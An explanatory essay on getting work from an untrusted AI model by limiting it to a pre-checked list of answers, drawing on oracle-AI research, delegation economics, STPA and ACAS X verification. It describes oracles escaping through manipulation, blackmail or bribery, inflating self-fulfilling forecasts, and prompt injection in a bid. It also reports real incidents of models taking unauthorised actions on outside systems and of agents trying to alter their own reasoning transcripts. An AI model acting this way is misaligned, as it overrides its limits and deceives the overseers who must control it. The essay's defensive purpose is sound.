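# Designing decisions so that any answer from an untrusted AI model is acceptable

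## What the design is and why anyone would use it

People can get work out of an AI model they have no good reason to trust by letting it choose only from a short list of answers, and writing the list so that they would accept any of them. Suppose a town council has two bids for repairing its library roof, £180,000 from builder A and £190,000 from builder B. Both prices fit the budget, both builders are licensed and insured, and a surveyor has confirmed that either plan would give a sound roof. The bids run to several hundred pages, which nobody at the council has time to compare, so the clerk gives them to the model and allows it to answer only "A", "B" or "neither". If it answers "A" or "B", the clerk signs with that builder. If it answers "neither", the clerk invites new bids in the spring and takes one only if it beats the original two, which the builders have agreed to hold open until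 June. A short program checks the model's output and discards anything other than the three permitted answers, including reasons, warnings and offers of further help.

If the model is good at reading bids, the town gets a better roof. If it is useless or worse, the town pays £10,000 more than it had to, waits until the summer, or both. The council decided beforehand that it could accept those outcomes.

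The following terms describe the general case. An *untrusted model* is an AI model whose answers may be wrong or harmful, whatever the cause. The *answer list* is the short, fixed set of answers that it may return. A *downstream action* is what people or ordinary software do when they receive a given answer, such as signing a contract. The *default action* is what they do when no valid answer arrives. In the clerk's case, this is signing with builder A. The *baseline* is what would have happened without the model. Here that is also signing with builder A, since a clerk with no time to read takes the cheaper bid. An *acceptable outcome* is one no worse than a limit that the council sets before it asks the model. The limit is usually relative to the baseline, such as at most £15,000 more expensive and at most a year later.

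The size of an answer list can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the information in one choice between two options, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. The clerk's three answers carry at most about 1.58 bits and a list of 32 answers at most 5, while a page of free text can carry thousands. Bits measure how much the model gets to choose, not how much harm the choice could do. A "yes" or "no" on whether to open a dam is a single bit. A short list is useful mainly because people can check every item on it.

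### Three reasons for distrust

The model might return "B" when "A" is the better bid because it made a mistake, such as misreading a table of slate thicknesses, or because its training left it with aims the council does not share. Builder B may also have hidden white text on page 212 telling any AI reader to favour builder B. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection and have separate defences against it. In all three cases, the clerk receives the same letter and sends out the same contract.

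*Worst-case analysis* judges a design by the most harmful answer the list permits, in the most unfavourable situation in which it could arrive. The cause of the answer makes no difference under this test, so if the council can tolerate what the hostile model could do, it can also tolerate the careless one and the white text. The cause would matter a good deal if the council were measuring average harm, because a careless model gives the worst answer only now and then, usually when it does little damage, whereas a hostile one can save it for when it would do the most.

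With this design, people don't have to diagnose why a model misbehaved, which is hard even afterwards with the records in hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, which suggests an accident. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the internet access was deliberate.

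Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism of the company for a letter to Congress that described incidents of this kind as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Since the developer gave two accounts of what went wrong, a town clerk should not have to decide which is right before hiring a roofer.

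### Why answering is a way of acting

The design comes from speculation about machines far more intelligent than people, where an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is attractive because a system that can't handle objects or connect to a network seems unable to do harm. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

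An oracle can do whatever its answers get people to do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect confinement, so that nothing gets out except the answers, and still find that the system could gain control through social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers that gradually shift events until somebody releases it. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the person playing the oracle talked their way out surprisingly often. Games between volunteers are weak evidence about any actual machine, but they make it harder to base a safety argument on the supervisor's firmness.

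An answer can also change the world without any deceit. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a simulation with 26 fictional companies in which a published forecast partly brings about its own truth: a company's profit comes to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company on course for a profit of 6. If the oracle forecasts 6, investors and customers respond, and the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast was right until people read it. By the same arithmetic a forecast of 10.5 would come exactly true, so a system that earned its reward for accuracy on published forecasts would have an incentive to inflate this one. (How to reward such systems is a subject of its own.)

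### Taking the dangerous output off the list

Armstrong and O'Rourke put the problem into a very small formal model. A person asks a question, which places the oracle in a starting state. The oracle then selects one output from the set

{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}.

Each of the outputs o₁ to oₙ is an ordinary answer that ends the episode with some reward. The output e eventually frees the oracle from its confinement through persuasion or trickery. It earns the maximum possible reward, and every other output earns strictly less, so a system that maximises its reward selects e. Greater intelligence makes this problem worse because it helps the system find e among all the things it could write.

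Armstrong and O'Rourke chose these pessimistic assumptions deliberately. They treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and suppose that at least one escaping output exists, reasoning that a remedy for the hardest case will also work in easier ones.

Their remedy restricts the oracle's answers and leaves its goal of escaping unchanged. The designers draw up a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ} of allowable answers, making sure that none could lead to escape, and the oracle can answer only from that list. It would still do better by returning e, but e is no longer available. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a *low-bandwidth oracle*. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and they think it highly unlikely that either word would get the system released.

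The logic is hard to fault, but nearly all of the difficulty is in "having made sure" that every answer is acceptable. For general messages, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest possible harmful message, and permitting only messages shorter than K. They give no way of calculating K, and there is probably no single value, because the harm a message does depends on what its readers have committed to do when they receive it. One word can be enough if somebody has promised to act on it. With a list of named answers, the designers can at least consider what each one would lead to.

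*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, used a looser definition: a low-bandwidth oracle must select its answers from a relatively small list, which restricts its scope for manipulation. This claim is weaker than the one in the formal model, and a comment under the post shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a hostile AI is about to emerge, and people ask the oracle to choose among several courses of action, one of which would happen to stop it. The oracle recommends a different one, the hostile AI wins, and it gives the oracle the greatest possible reward. The scenario is far-fetched, but its structure is ordinary. Every item on the list looked harmless when people wrote it down, but one of them was e in the situation that actually arose. The oracle may have been able to tell which one, using information that the people who wrote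 the list didn't have.

### The condition every answer has to meet

Escape is only one kind of harm, and a model that reads roofing bids has no confinement to escape. The general version of the remedy therefore drops e and removes any answer that could lead to an unacceptable outcome. That is, for every answer a on the list and every situation s in which it may arrive, the outcome of action(a) in s must meet the limit.

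Write V(x, s) for how good the outcome is when people take action x in situation s, b for the baseline, and d for the largest loss that they will tolerate. Then the condition is

V(action(a), s) ≥ V(b, s) − d, for every a in L and every s in S,

where S is the set of situations in which an answer may arrive. The council's limit has two parts, money and time, and each needs its own inequality. The default action has to pass as well, since a model can fail to give a valid answer as easily as it can give a bad one.

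The inequality does not depend on the model. In situation s, the model returns m(s), which is either an item on L or not a valid answer. The inequality holds in every situation for every item on L and for the default action, so it holds whatever function m is. The council therefore stays within d of the baseline whether the model always picks the best bid, picks at random or was built to cause as much damage as possible, though these models differ in how much good they do. This reasoning assumes that nothing except the answer gets out of the model. It also covers only one question asked once, and several answers that are each acceptable alone can be unacceptable together.

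Most of the work is in covering "every situation". Suppose builder B goes bankrupt the night before the answer arrives. Signing with B would now break the limit, even though the answer "B" is the same. Or suppose a storm tears the roof open in December. Choosing "neither", which had looked cautious, would now leave the books in the rain until summer. The clerk cannot foresee every such event, so S is always somebody's judgement of what might happen, and the guarantee does not cover situations that nobody thought of.

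### Trusting, monitoring and correcting the model

People usually try to make a model safe to use by working on the model or by watching it. They can *trust* it, relying on evidence about its character, such as its conduct in tests. They can *monitor* it and step in when something seems wrong, which works as long as they recognise the problem in time. They can also *correct* it through retraining, which also depends on somebody first finding a fault. Writing the answer list instead takes knowledge of contracts, roofs and clerks, which a surveyor or a lawyer can supply without knowing anything about AI. A council could use the list alongside all three other methods. AI control is the more general study of how to get useful work from models that may be working against the people who use them.

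Attempts to detect misbehavior by AI models have gone badly this year. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' actions when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the agents had tried to modify the transcripts of their own reasoning. Manning's colleague Alan Chan described the AI tools investigators used to go through the records as "super, super unreliable". These failures involved agents that could take long sequences of actions, and a monitor has far less to miss when a model can only choose among three answers.

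The evidence for trust is better, though it falls well short of the standard for a bridge inspection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. Misalignment here means aims or dispositions at odds with what the developer intended. The report lists limitations of this argument, including the possibility that the models have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

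Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their own effort as relatively lightweight.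 They published under an agreement that gave Anthropic a veto, though the company made no redactions.

Reassurance based on a model's limited capability no longer holds once models pass those limits. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. The next models will be stronger, and someone will have to argue afresh for trusting them. The clerk's argument is about the options, two contracts and a postponement, so it needs no revision when the council changes models, provided that only the answer gets out.

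## Choosing the question and the list of answers

The library roof decision suited an untrusted model because the options existed before anyone thought of asking a model. If the clerk had asked "What should we do about the roof?", the model could have given any answer, and someone would have had to judge it. The design works best when people can list their options in advance but would struggle to pick the best one.

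Asking an untrusted model to choose from a list is pointless when people can easily test the options themselves. An entry in *Contest* proposed using an oracle to recover lost bitcoin passwords. Someone replied that if the owners could give the oracle a list of passwords to choose from, they could try them all themselves.

### What each format permits

A model that answers "yes" or "no" picks between two actions, and the wording of the question decides which two. If a council clerk asks whether the repaired roof is safe enough to reopen the library, a false "yes" puts readers under a bad roof. The clerk could instead ask another yes-or-no question, whether the surveyor should make a second visit. A false "yes" then costs the council a surveyor's fee, and a false "no" leaves it relying on the first visit, as it would have done anyway.

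Adding options to the list can improve the best available outcome, but it can never improve the worst one. If the clerk adds a third builder whose licence nobody has checked, a hostile model can pick that builder as easily as either of the other two.

A list of answers can be long if every answer leads to the same sort of action, because people can then judge the action once. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) split the prize for low-bandwidth questions between two entrants, Wei_Dai and William_S, whose ideas differ greatly in the harm they allow. Wei_Dai's oracle predicts where police will find evidence of a serious crime. Each possible answer combines coordinates on Earth with a place to look, such as "basement" or "browser history". The coordinates alone take about 42 bits if the Earth's surface is divided into ten-metre squares. Nobody could read the whole list, but people can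 still judge the rule that police search wherever the model points, which would let a hostile model send officers into any home. William_S's oracle helps people criticise a plan. They write down possible lines of thought, the oracle picks one, and they spend a fixed period on that one and another drawn at random, so the worst answer wastes some of their time.

A score often contains more detail than anyone uses. If the council pays every contractor whose work scores at least 60 out of 100, the 101 possible scores carry about 6.7 bits, but the decision to pay uses only one bit. The designers can count the different actions a score can lead to and offer only that many scores. The worst score is the one that leads to the worst action, and it may not be at either end of the scale. For example, a middling score that leaves a family on a waiting list may do more harm than a low one that sends them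 to another office the same day.

Asking for a ranking gives the model even more choice that goes unused. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a full ranking carries about 22 bits, while a choice of the top item carries only 3.3. One entrant in *Contest* wanted to commission several film scripts that would raise public support for research into greatly extending human life, and have the oracle rank them by expected impact. The entrant had earlier suggested having an oracle predict the text of such a work, but saw a risk that it would insert subversive messages. Ranking scripts written by people reduces that risk, though the entrant thought the resulting film might have less impact. If the producers film only the top script, the worst the oracle can do is put the weakest script first, so they should leave out any script they would be unwilling to film.

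Another entry has the oracle rank a million experiments, an answer of about 18 million bits, and puts a program between the oracle and its readers. The program picks three of the experiments at random for people to carry out. It keeps the names of the oracle's top ten, in shuffled order, and a record of which of the three the oracle ranked highest and lowest. It deletes everything else, so fewer than 200 bits reach anyone.

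A quota fixes how many times the model may use each answer. Suppose a council owns 100 boilers and knows that ten are faulty, but not which ten. An inspection costs £100, and catching a fault early saves £800 in emergency repairs. The baseline is to inspect none, since inspecting all 100 would cost £10,000 to save £8,000. A perfect and honest model marks the ten faulty boilers for inspection and saves the council £7,000 after costs. If the model may mark any number of boilers, a hostile one can mark the 90 sound boilers and waste £9,000. A quota of exactly ten limits the waste to £1,000.

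The quota works badly when the council has guessed the number of faults wrongly. If 25 boilers are faulty, even an honest model has to leave 15 of them unmarked. The list of possible answers is also very long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to mark ten boilers out of 100 (44 bits). The council therefore has to consider whether marking any ten would be acceptable, even if they were the ten that heat a block of sheltered housing and all were switched off for inspection on the same January morning.

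### Allow, refuse or ask a person

People also use models to oversee other work. Suppose the council's accounting software proposes 200 payments a day, and a finance officer approves or rejects each one. The council adds a model that reads each approved payment and answers "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person".

In this arrangement, if the model answers "allow", the council pays a bill that it would have paid anyway. That outcome is the baseline, so it meets the limit in every situation, and the council only has to check the other two answers. But if the council moves the officer to other work and lets the model approve payments alone, the worst case for "allow" becomes paying the largest fraudulent invoice that anyone can get into the queue. An answer that can only add caution is easier to accept than one that grants permission, because its worst case doesn't depend on what someone else has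 proposed.

The council can move from one arrangement to the other without deciding to. This happens if the officer starts skimming invoices because the model will look at them later, since the model's "allow" then begins to serve as permission.

Adding cautious answers can also cause harm. A model that refuses everything leaves all the suppliers unpaid. One that always answers "ask a person" creates ten hours of review a day, at three minutes a payment, and a tired reviewer may approve a bad invoice. Refusal is also dangerous when the proposed action is protective, such as closing a valve or installing a security fix. The council could have software count the model's objections and, after the tenth in a day, pay the remaining approved bills without consulting it. A hostile model could then delay only ten payments a day, but it could choose which ones, perhaps including an insurance premium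 due that night.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses a related arrangement, in which a weak AI monitor either allows a stronger AI to act or imposes a default action. If the monitor always blocks, people always get the default and gain nothing from the stronger AI. The paper also considers a monitor that sets the stronger AI's rewards, and constructs a menu of reward schedules that leads to the best action for the human even if the monitor is biased in an unknown way. This result is stronger than any list of permitted answers can offer, but it relies on both AIs having preferences of a particular mathematical form and responding to rewards accordingly.

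### Who writes the options

People or ordinary software can write the options. Software could, for instance, list every company on a stock exchange. A model that people have separate grounds to trust can also draft them. The untrusted model can't safely write them, even if the list is short. If it writes three options and then picks one, the pick carries very little information, but the options can carry as much as three pages of free text. Any of them could be the escaping output e from Armstrong and O'Rourke's model. Having a person make the final choice doesn't help if all three options serve the untrusted model's purpose.

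One *Contest* entry made the mistake of letting oracles write the list of answers. Three oracles would each draft an international agreement, for example on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and a low-bandwidth oracle would pick the draft most likely to work. Although the low-bandwidth oracle could give only three answers, an oracle would still have written the entire text of the chosen treaty.

Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, arrived at preset answers while looking for a way to ensure that an AI's output could credibly have come from something else. He first thought of comparing it with the output of a whole brain emulation (WBE), a simulation of a person's brain, then realised that a chatbot would do for short outputs and that some questions need even less. If people want to know which of 1,000 stocks will rise the most in a year, the comparison can be a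 program that picks one at random, so each answer has a base rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Armstrong also used the name *selective oracle* for a system that chooses among predetermined answers. In a variant, online users submit the answers and the AI selects the best. If nobody turns the AI on, a random submission wins.

Imagining that an answer will be drawn at random is a useful check on a list, because most people would look through the items before agreeing to the draw. But this check is too lenient, because a random draw would probably miss a single ruinous item among 1,000, while a hostile model would pick it every time. Someone also has to vet any online submissions, since anyone could have sent them.

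Several contest entries came with no list of answers. One batch asked which direction of work on AI safety was best, and what the most important question to ask was, in under 100 words. A reply ruled out the whole batch for a low-bandwidth oracle because "you need a list of answers", and warned that unrestricted outputs would be highly dangerous. This was slightly unfair, because one question in the batch asked for a yes or no on whether safe superintelligent AI was possible in theory. But its author hadn't described what anybody would do on hearing "yes", so there was no way to work out how much harm a false "yes" could cause.

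### Answers that make themselves true

Even with a good list, a question is a poor choice if naming an answer is enough to make it correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a question as *top answer preserving* when the best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. If R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, and ∅ is a blank answer, the condition is

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over the list L.

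Suppose a tourist board asks an AI model which of three cafés will be busiest next summer, and prints the answer in its guide. Without a mention in the guide, the cafés would serve 300, 280 and 100 customers a day. If a mention brings in 10 more a day, only the first café can be the right answer. But if it brings in 50 more, naming the second café would raise it to 330 and make that answer right too. The model could then choose which of the two cafés gets the extra customers, and its answer would be accurate either way.

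### Limiting an agent who knows more

Economists have long studied how to restrict the choices of a better-informed agent. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, trace the standard model to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977. In this model, a principal decides how much discretion to give an agent that knows more about the situation but has different preferences. The principal can't tie the agent's pay to its actions, and can only choose which actions to permit. The agent then takes the permitted action it likes best.

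For example, suppose a council's head of repairs can see how much each job needs, which is equally likely to be any sum up to £100,000, and always wants to spend £20,000 more than that. The council can't see the need, and its loss is the square of the error. A spending cap prevents some of the waste but leaves the largest jobs short of money. Working in units of £100,000, with b = 0.2 for the bias and c for the cap, the council's expected loss is

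b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

The loss is smallest at c = 1 − b, a cap of £80,000. It is then 0.029, compared with 0.040 if there is no cap and 0.083 if the council spends £50,000 on every job.

In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give conditions under which the best permitted set is an unbroken range like this one, and show that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases, the principal may do better by offering a few separate options, as an answer list does. Amador and colleagues also give conditions for this, and mention hospitals that have volunteers choose from predetermined shifts.

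The £80,000 cap is right only if the council knows about the £20,000 bias. If the head of repairs tended to spend too little, the council would need a minimum instead. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic models of delegation assume a known bias, and calls this unrealistic for AI systems.

### Rankings and quotas when the preferences are unknown

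*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) drops that assumption. The principal delegates several decisions and knows only that the agent's preferences belong to some broad set. Frankel looks for the rule that gives the principal the best result against the worst agent in the set.

One of the paper's examples is a teacher who marks essays for a school. She may be lenient or harsh, or she may fail too many pupils while giving out too many top marks. If she can choose the marks freely, she will act on these preferences. Suppose instead that the school fixes the mark for each place in advance and asks her only to rank the essays. A lenient teacher can no longer raise the total, so she may as well give the best mark to the best essay.

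This relies on a condition called *increasing differences*, which both the school and the teacher must satisfy. For any marks a₂ > a₁ and any essay qualities θ₂ > θ₁,

U(a₂, θ₂) − U(a₁, θ₂) ≥ U(a₂, θ₁) − U(a₁, θ₁).

Raising a mark is worth at least as much on the better essay as on the worse one. If a ranking gives the better essay the lower mark, swapping the two marks can't make either party worse off, so both are content with the honest order. Frankel proves that no other rule does better against the worst agent, provided the set of possible preferences includes certain extreme ones.

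Ranking requires the teacher to see all the essays first. If she has to mark each one before seeing the next, the school can give her a list of marks to use exactly once each. Frankel shows that this quota is the best rule under a stronger assumption about preferences, but it uses less of her knowledge than ranking does. With two essays, the quota achieves 18.75% of the possible gain from her knowledge and ranking achieves 33%. With three, the figures are 30.5% and 50%. When the decisions can wait, it is therefore better to collect the cases into a batch before asking.

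A hostile model may fall outside the theorem. The worst agent in Frankel's set can be very biased, but it still wants better essays to get better marks, whereas a saboteur would want the reverse. The theorem also averages over the possible essays, while a worst-case analysis would use the least favourable set of essays.

Frankel's setting can still be used to calculate how much damage a saboteur could do. Suppose each essay's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the school's loss is the squared error in the mark. Without a teacher, the school gives every essay ½. If the school fixes the marks for two essays in advance, the best choices are ⅓ for the worse essay and ⅔ for the better one, and a hostile teacher swaps them. If she can give any mark from 0 to 1, she gives 1 to every essay of quality below ½ and 0 to the rest. The average loss per essay in each case is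 as follows.

| How the school gets its marks | Two essays | Ten essays |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| No teacher, every essay gets ½ | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Hostile ranking | 0.167 | 0.288 |
| Hostile teacher, free choice of marks | 0.583 | 0.583 |

Fixing the marks removes about 70% of the hostile teacher's damage in a batch of two essays and half of it in a batch of ten. It never brings the loss down to the baseline, so the school still has to decide whether it could tolerate a reversed ranking. Larger batches increase both the benefit of an honest ranking and the harm from a hostile one.

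*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI that advises on which patients to treat and either shares the designer's goals or has exactly the opposite ones. The designer limits the harm by restricting what the AI is told, so that its advice can affect only a small share of patients. If 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI can only distinguish 1% of patients from the other 99%, it can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated. This protection works only if fairly few patients need treatment. When half of them do, a false report can get either the 1% or the 99% treated. A quota on treatments would work in both cases, because it limits how many patients the designer treats, whatever the AI reports.

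## Checking what each answer would lead to

A list of answers is only as safe as the worst one on it, so someone has to work out what each answer could lead to before the question is given to the model. The check takes five steps, and a council could do it for the library roof in an afternoon.

1. List everything that can arrive. This means each permitted answer, silence, and any output that the program discards. Silence needs a deadline, since a clerk who waits indefinitely for a reply never signs anything. Here the deadline is noon on Friday.
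2. List the situations in which each answer may arrive. One way to find them is to write down everything the action relies on, such as the builder's solvency, the weather and the dates, and suppose that each in turn goes wrong.
3. Trace the downstream action in each situation until it reaches something people care about, such as money, delay or wet books.
4. Compare the result with the baseline in the same situation, and then with the limit. If builder A goes bankrupt a week after signing, the answer "A" costs the council its deposit. But the clerk would have signed with A anyway, so the answer still passes.
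5. Record the assumption that makes the answer acceptable, and who would notice if it stopped being true.

Suppose that builders want a 20% deposit and that builder A would finish in November. The limit is still £15,000 and a year.

| What arrives | Situation | Compared with signing with A at once | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | Any | A few days later | Passes if A's price still stands on Friday |
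| Nothing, or invalid output | Any | A few days later | Passes if the clerk keeps to the deadline |
| "B" | B is trading normally | £10,000 dearer | Passes if B can finish within a year of A |
| "B" | B went bankrupt overnight | £38,000 deposit lost | Fails |
| "neither" | Dry winter | Roof finished in the summer | Passes if both builders hold their prices until June |
| "neither" | A December storm opens the roof | Books ruined | Fails |

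One failing row is enough to fail an answer, so "B" and "neither" both need repairs before the clerk can use the list.

### Answers that are harmless on average

A failing row matters even if its situation is unlikely, because a hostile model can give the harmful answer only when that situation arises. Letting the row through would be reasonable if the model's answer had nothing to do with the situation.

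Suppose a council has one gritting lorry, which can treat only one of two hills before the morning traffic. On half of all freezing nights ice forms on the north hill, and on the other half it forms on the south. An icy hill without grit leads to two minor crashes. The baseline of always gritting the north hill averages one crash a night, and so does always gritting the south hill. Both answers therefore look harmless, but a hostile model that has seen the forecast can raise the average to two by naming the dry hill every night.

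Write ℓ(a, s) for the loss from answer a in situation s, and p(s) for the probability of that situation. A model that gives answer a regardless of the situation causes an average loss of

Σ p(s) ℓ(a, s),

while a hostile model that knows the situation can cause

Σ p(s) maxₐ ℓ(a, s).

The second sum is never smaller than the first, and any difference comes from the information the model has. A worst-case analysis goes further and drops the probabilities, because nobody can be sure how often the bad situation will occur or how long the model would wait for it.

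### Four ways an action can be unsafe

People who fill in such a table tend to think of wrong answers and forget late ones. Safety engineers have a method that makes late answers harder to forget, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They use it to look for accidents that arise from the way parts of a system interact, even when no part has broken. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and ask how each command could lead to a loss. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives four ways and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes.

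| How the action is unsafe | Aircraft brakes | The clerk's list |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | No braking after landing | No answer comes, and the clerk never signs |
| Given when it should not be | Braking during a normal takeoff | "B" comes after B has gone bankrupt |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | "A" comes after A's offer has lapsed |
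| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Braking ends while the aircraft is still fast | The postponement runs past June, when both offers lapse |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but this applies only to the kinds of unsafe action, and analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves. Every entry must name a context, because designers would never have included a command that was unsafe in all contexts. The context must be the real state of affairs, not what somebody believes. "B comes after B has gone bankrupt" is a proper entry, but "B comes when the model wrongly thinks B is solvent" is not, because it describes a cause.

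The handbook describes STPA as a "worst-case analysis method", so analysts record an unsafe action even when a safeguard exists. The council's solicitor would probably notice that builder B had gone bankrupt, but the row stays in the table. Analysts can remove it only if the solicitor's check becomes part of the action, so that the clerk cannot sign without it.

In the last stage of STPA, analysts ask why an unsafe command might occur, and why a good command might not have its proper effect. They don't need to ask why an untrusted model might give an unsafe answer, since they already assume it will give the worst one. But they still have to ask the second question. For example, the model may correctly return "A" on Thursday, but the clerk's letter may sit in a tray until A's offer lapses.

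The evidence that STPA works better than older methods is encouraging but thin. Its inventors report that it found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two of those methods, using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements but took the students longer. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery could have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also applied STPA to an AI research assistant of unknown trustworthiness and found causes of harm that an earlier safety argument had not made explicit.

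Two studies from 2026 apply the method to ordinary uses of AI. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Each ability is harmless alone, and no attacker is involved.

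Doshi and colleagues start by listing the people affected and what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss. For example, if someone values privacy, the loss is a leak of private information. They then identify behaviour that could cause the loss and write a rule against it that software outside the agent can enforce, such as a ban on emails containing details private to anyone other than the recipient. In a preliminary test, a program searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length in a simplified model of the system. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. When both the answers and the situations are finite, a search like this can trace what each answer would lead to, so a reviewer doesn't have to, but it covers only what the simplified model includes.

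*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action it identifies is an order to stop that comes only after the agent has produced something harmful. The order may be late because the safety team made the right decision but had to wait for approval, or because the warning waited in a queue. A default action that depends on somebody stepping in has the same weakness, so the reviewer should write down how long that person has to act.

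### Checking every advisory in an aircraft warning system

ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions, chooses from a fixed list of answers that researchers checked in billions of situations. It can give a pilot one of 16 instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more", or it can return "clear of conflict", which means that no action is necessary. (The study did not cover a further advisory, for encounters with several aircraft.) ACAS X chooses by looking up scores in a very large table. Its designers computed the scores with an optimisation that makes near collisions as unlikely as possible and, as a lower priority, avoids disturbing pilots.

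To check the table, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out the conditions under which each advisory is safe, proved that those conditions prevent near collisions, and compared them with what the table recommends. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

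For the first step, take an advisory to climb. Let v be the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the other aircraft, u the speed it should reach, and a the acceleration with which the pilot responds. If the pilot reacts at once and does the least the advisory requires, the aircraft's height after t seconds is

h(t) = vt + at²/2 until it reaches speed u, and

h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on.

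Suppose the other aircraft starts at distance r and height H, and the two close at speed c. The advisory is safe if, at every later moment,

|r − ct| > 500 or h(t) − H > 100.

That is, either the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally, or the climbing one is already well above the other. If its pilot climbs harder than required, it only ends up higher.

For example, suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and close at 800 feet a second. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet a second, and accelerates at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe if the two start more than about 4,940 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 8,940 feet. Whether the advisory is safe therefore depends on how quickly the pilot follows it. Jeannin and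 colleagues made a more pessimistic assumption, that the pilot might accelerate up or down at a third of gravity during the delay.

In the second step, they used theorem-proving software to prove that no near collision can occur if the aircraft start in a safe position and the system issues only advisories that meet their conditions. This holds for any number of successive advisories, as long as the other aircraft flies straight and the pilot complies.

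The third step was to check every situation in the table by brute force. The table covers 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 states of the previous advisory, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles, which combine to give 648,591,384,375 situations. Because the safety conditions are formulas, a computer could check each situation with a little arithmetic, without simulating the flight.

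With a pilot who takes three seconds to react, 15,160,434,734 situations (2.3%) were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advisory failed the conditions although another available advisory would have met them. With an immediate reaction, the share was 2.4%. The remaining 97.7% in the three-second case is not the share of safe advice, because it includes situations in which no advisory could meet the conditions, such as two aircraft already too close to turn away from each other.

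Jeannin and colleagues describe four counterexamples. In one, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that was 1,200 feet above it and descending just as fast. If both had carried on, they would have passed each other safely. The table gave "do not climb", and a pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off into the other's path, with a near collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of timing in the table, which the designers then began improving. In another counterexample, the table also gave "do not climb", but the pilot took three seconds to react and climbed harder in the meantime. Obeying then brought the two aircraft together, whereas an advisory to keep climbing would have lowered the risk.

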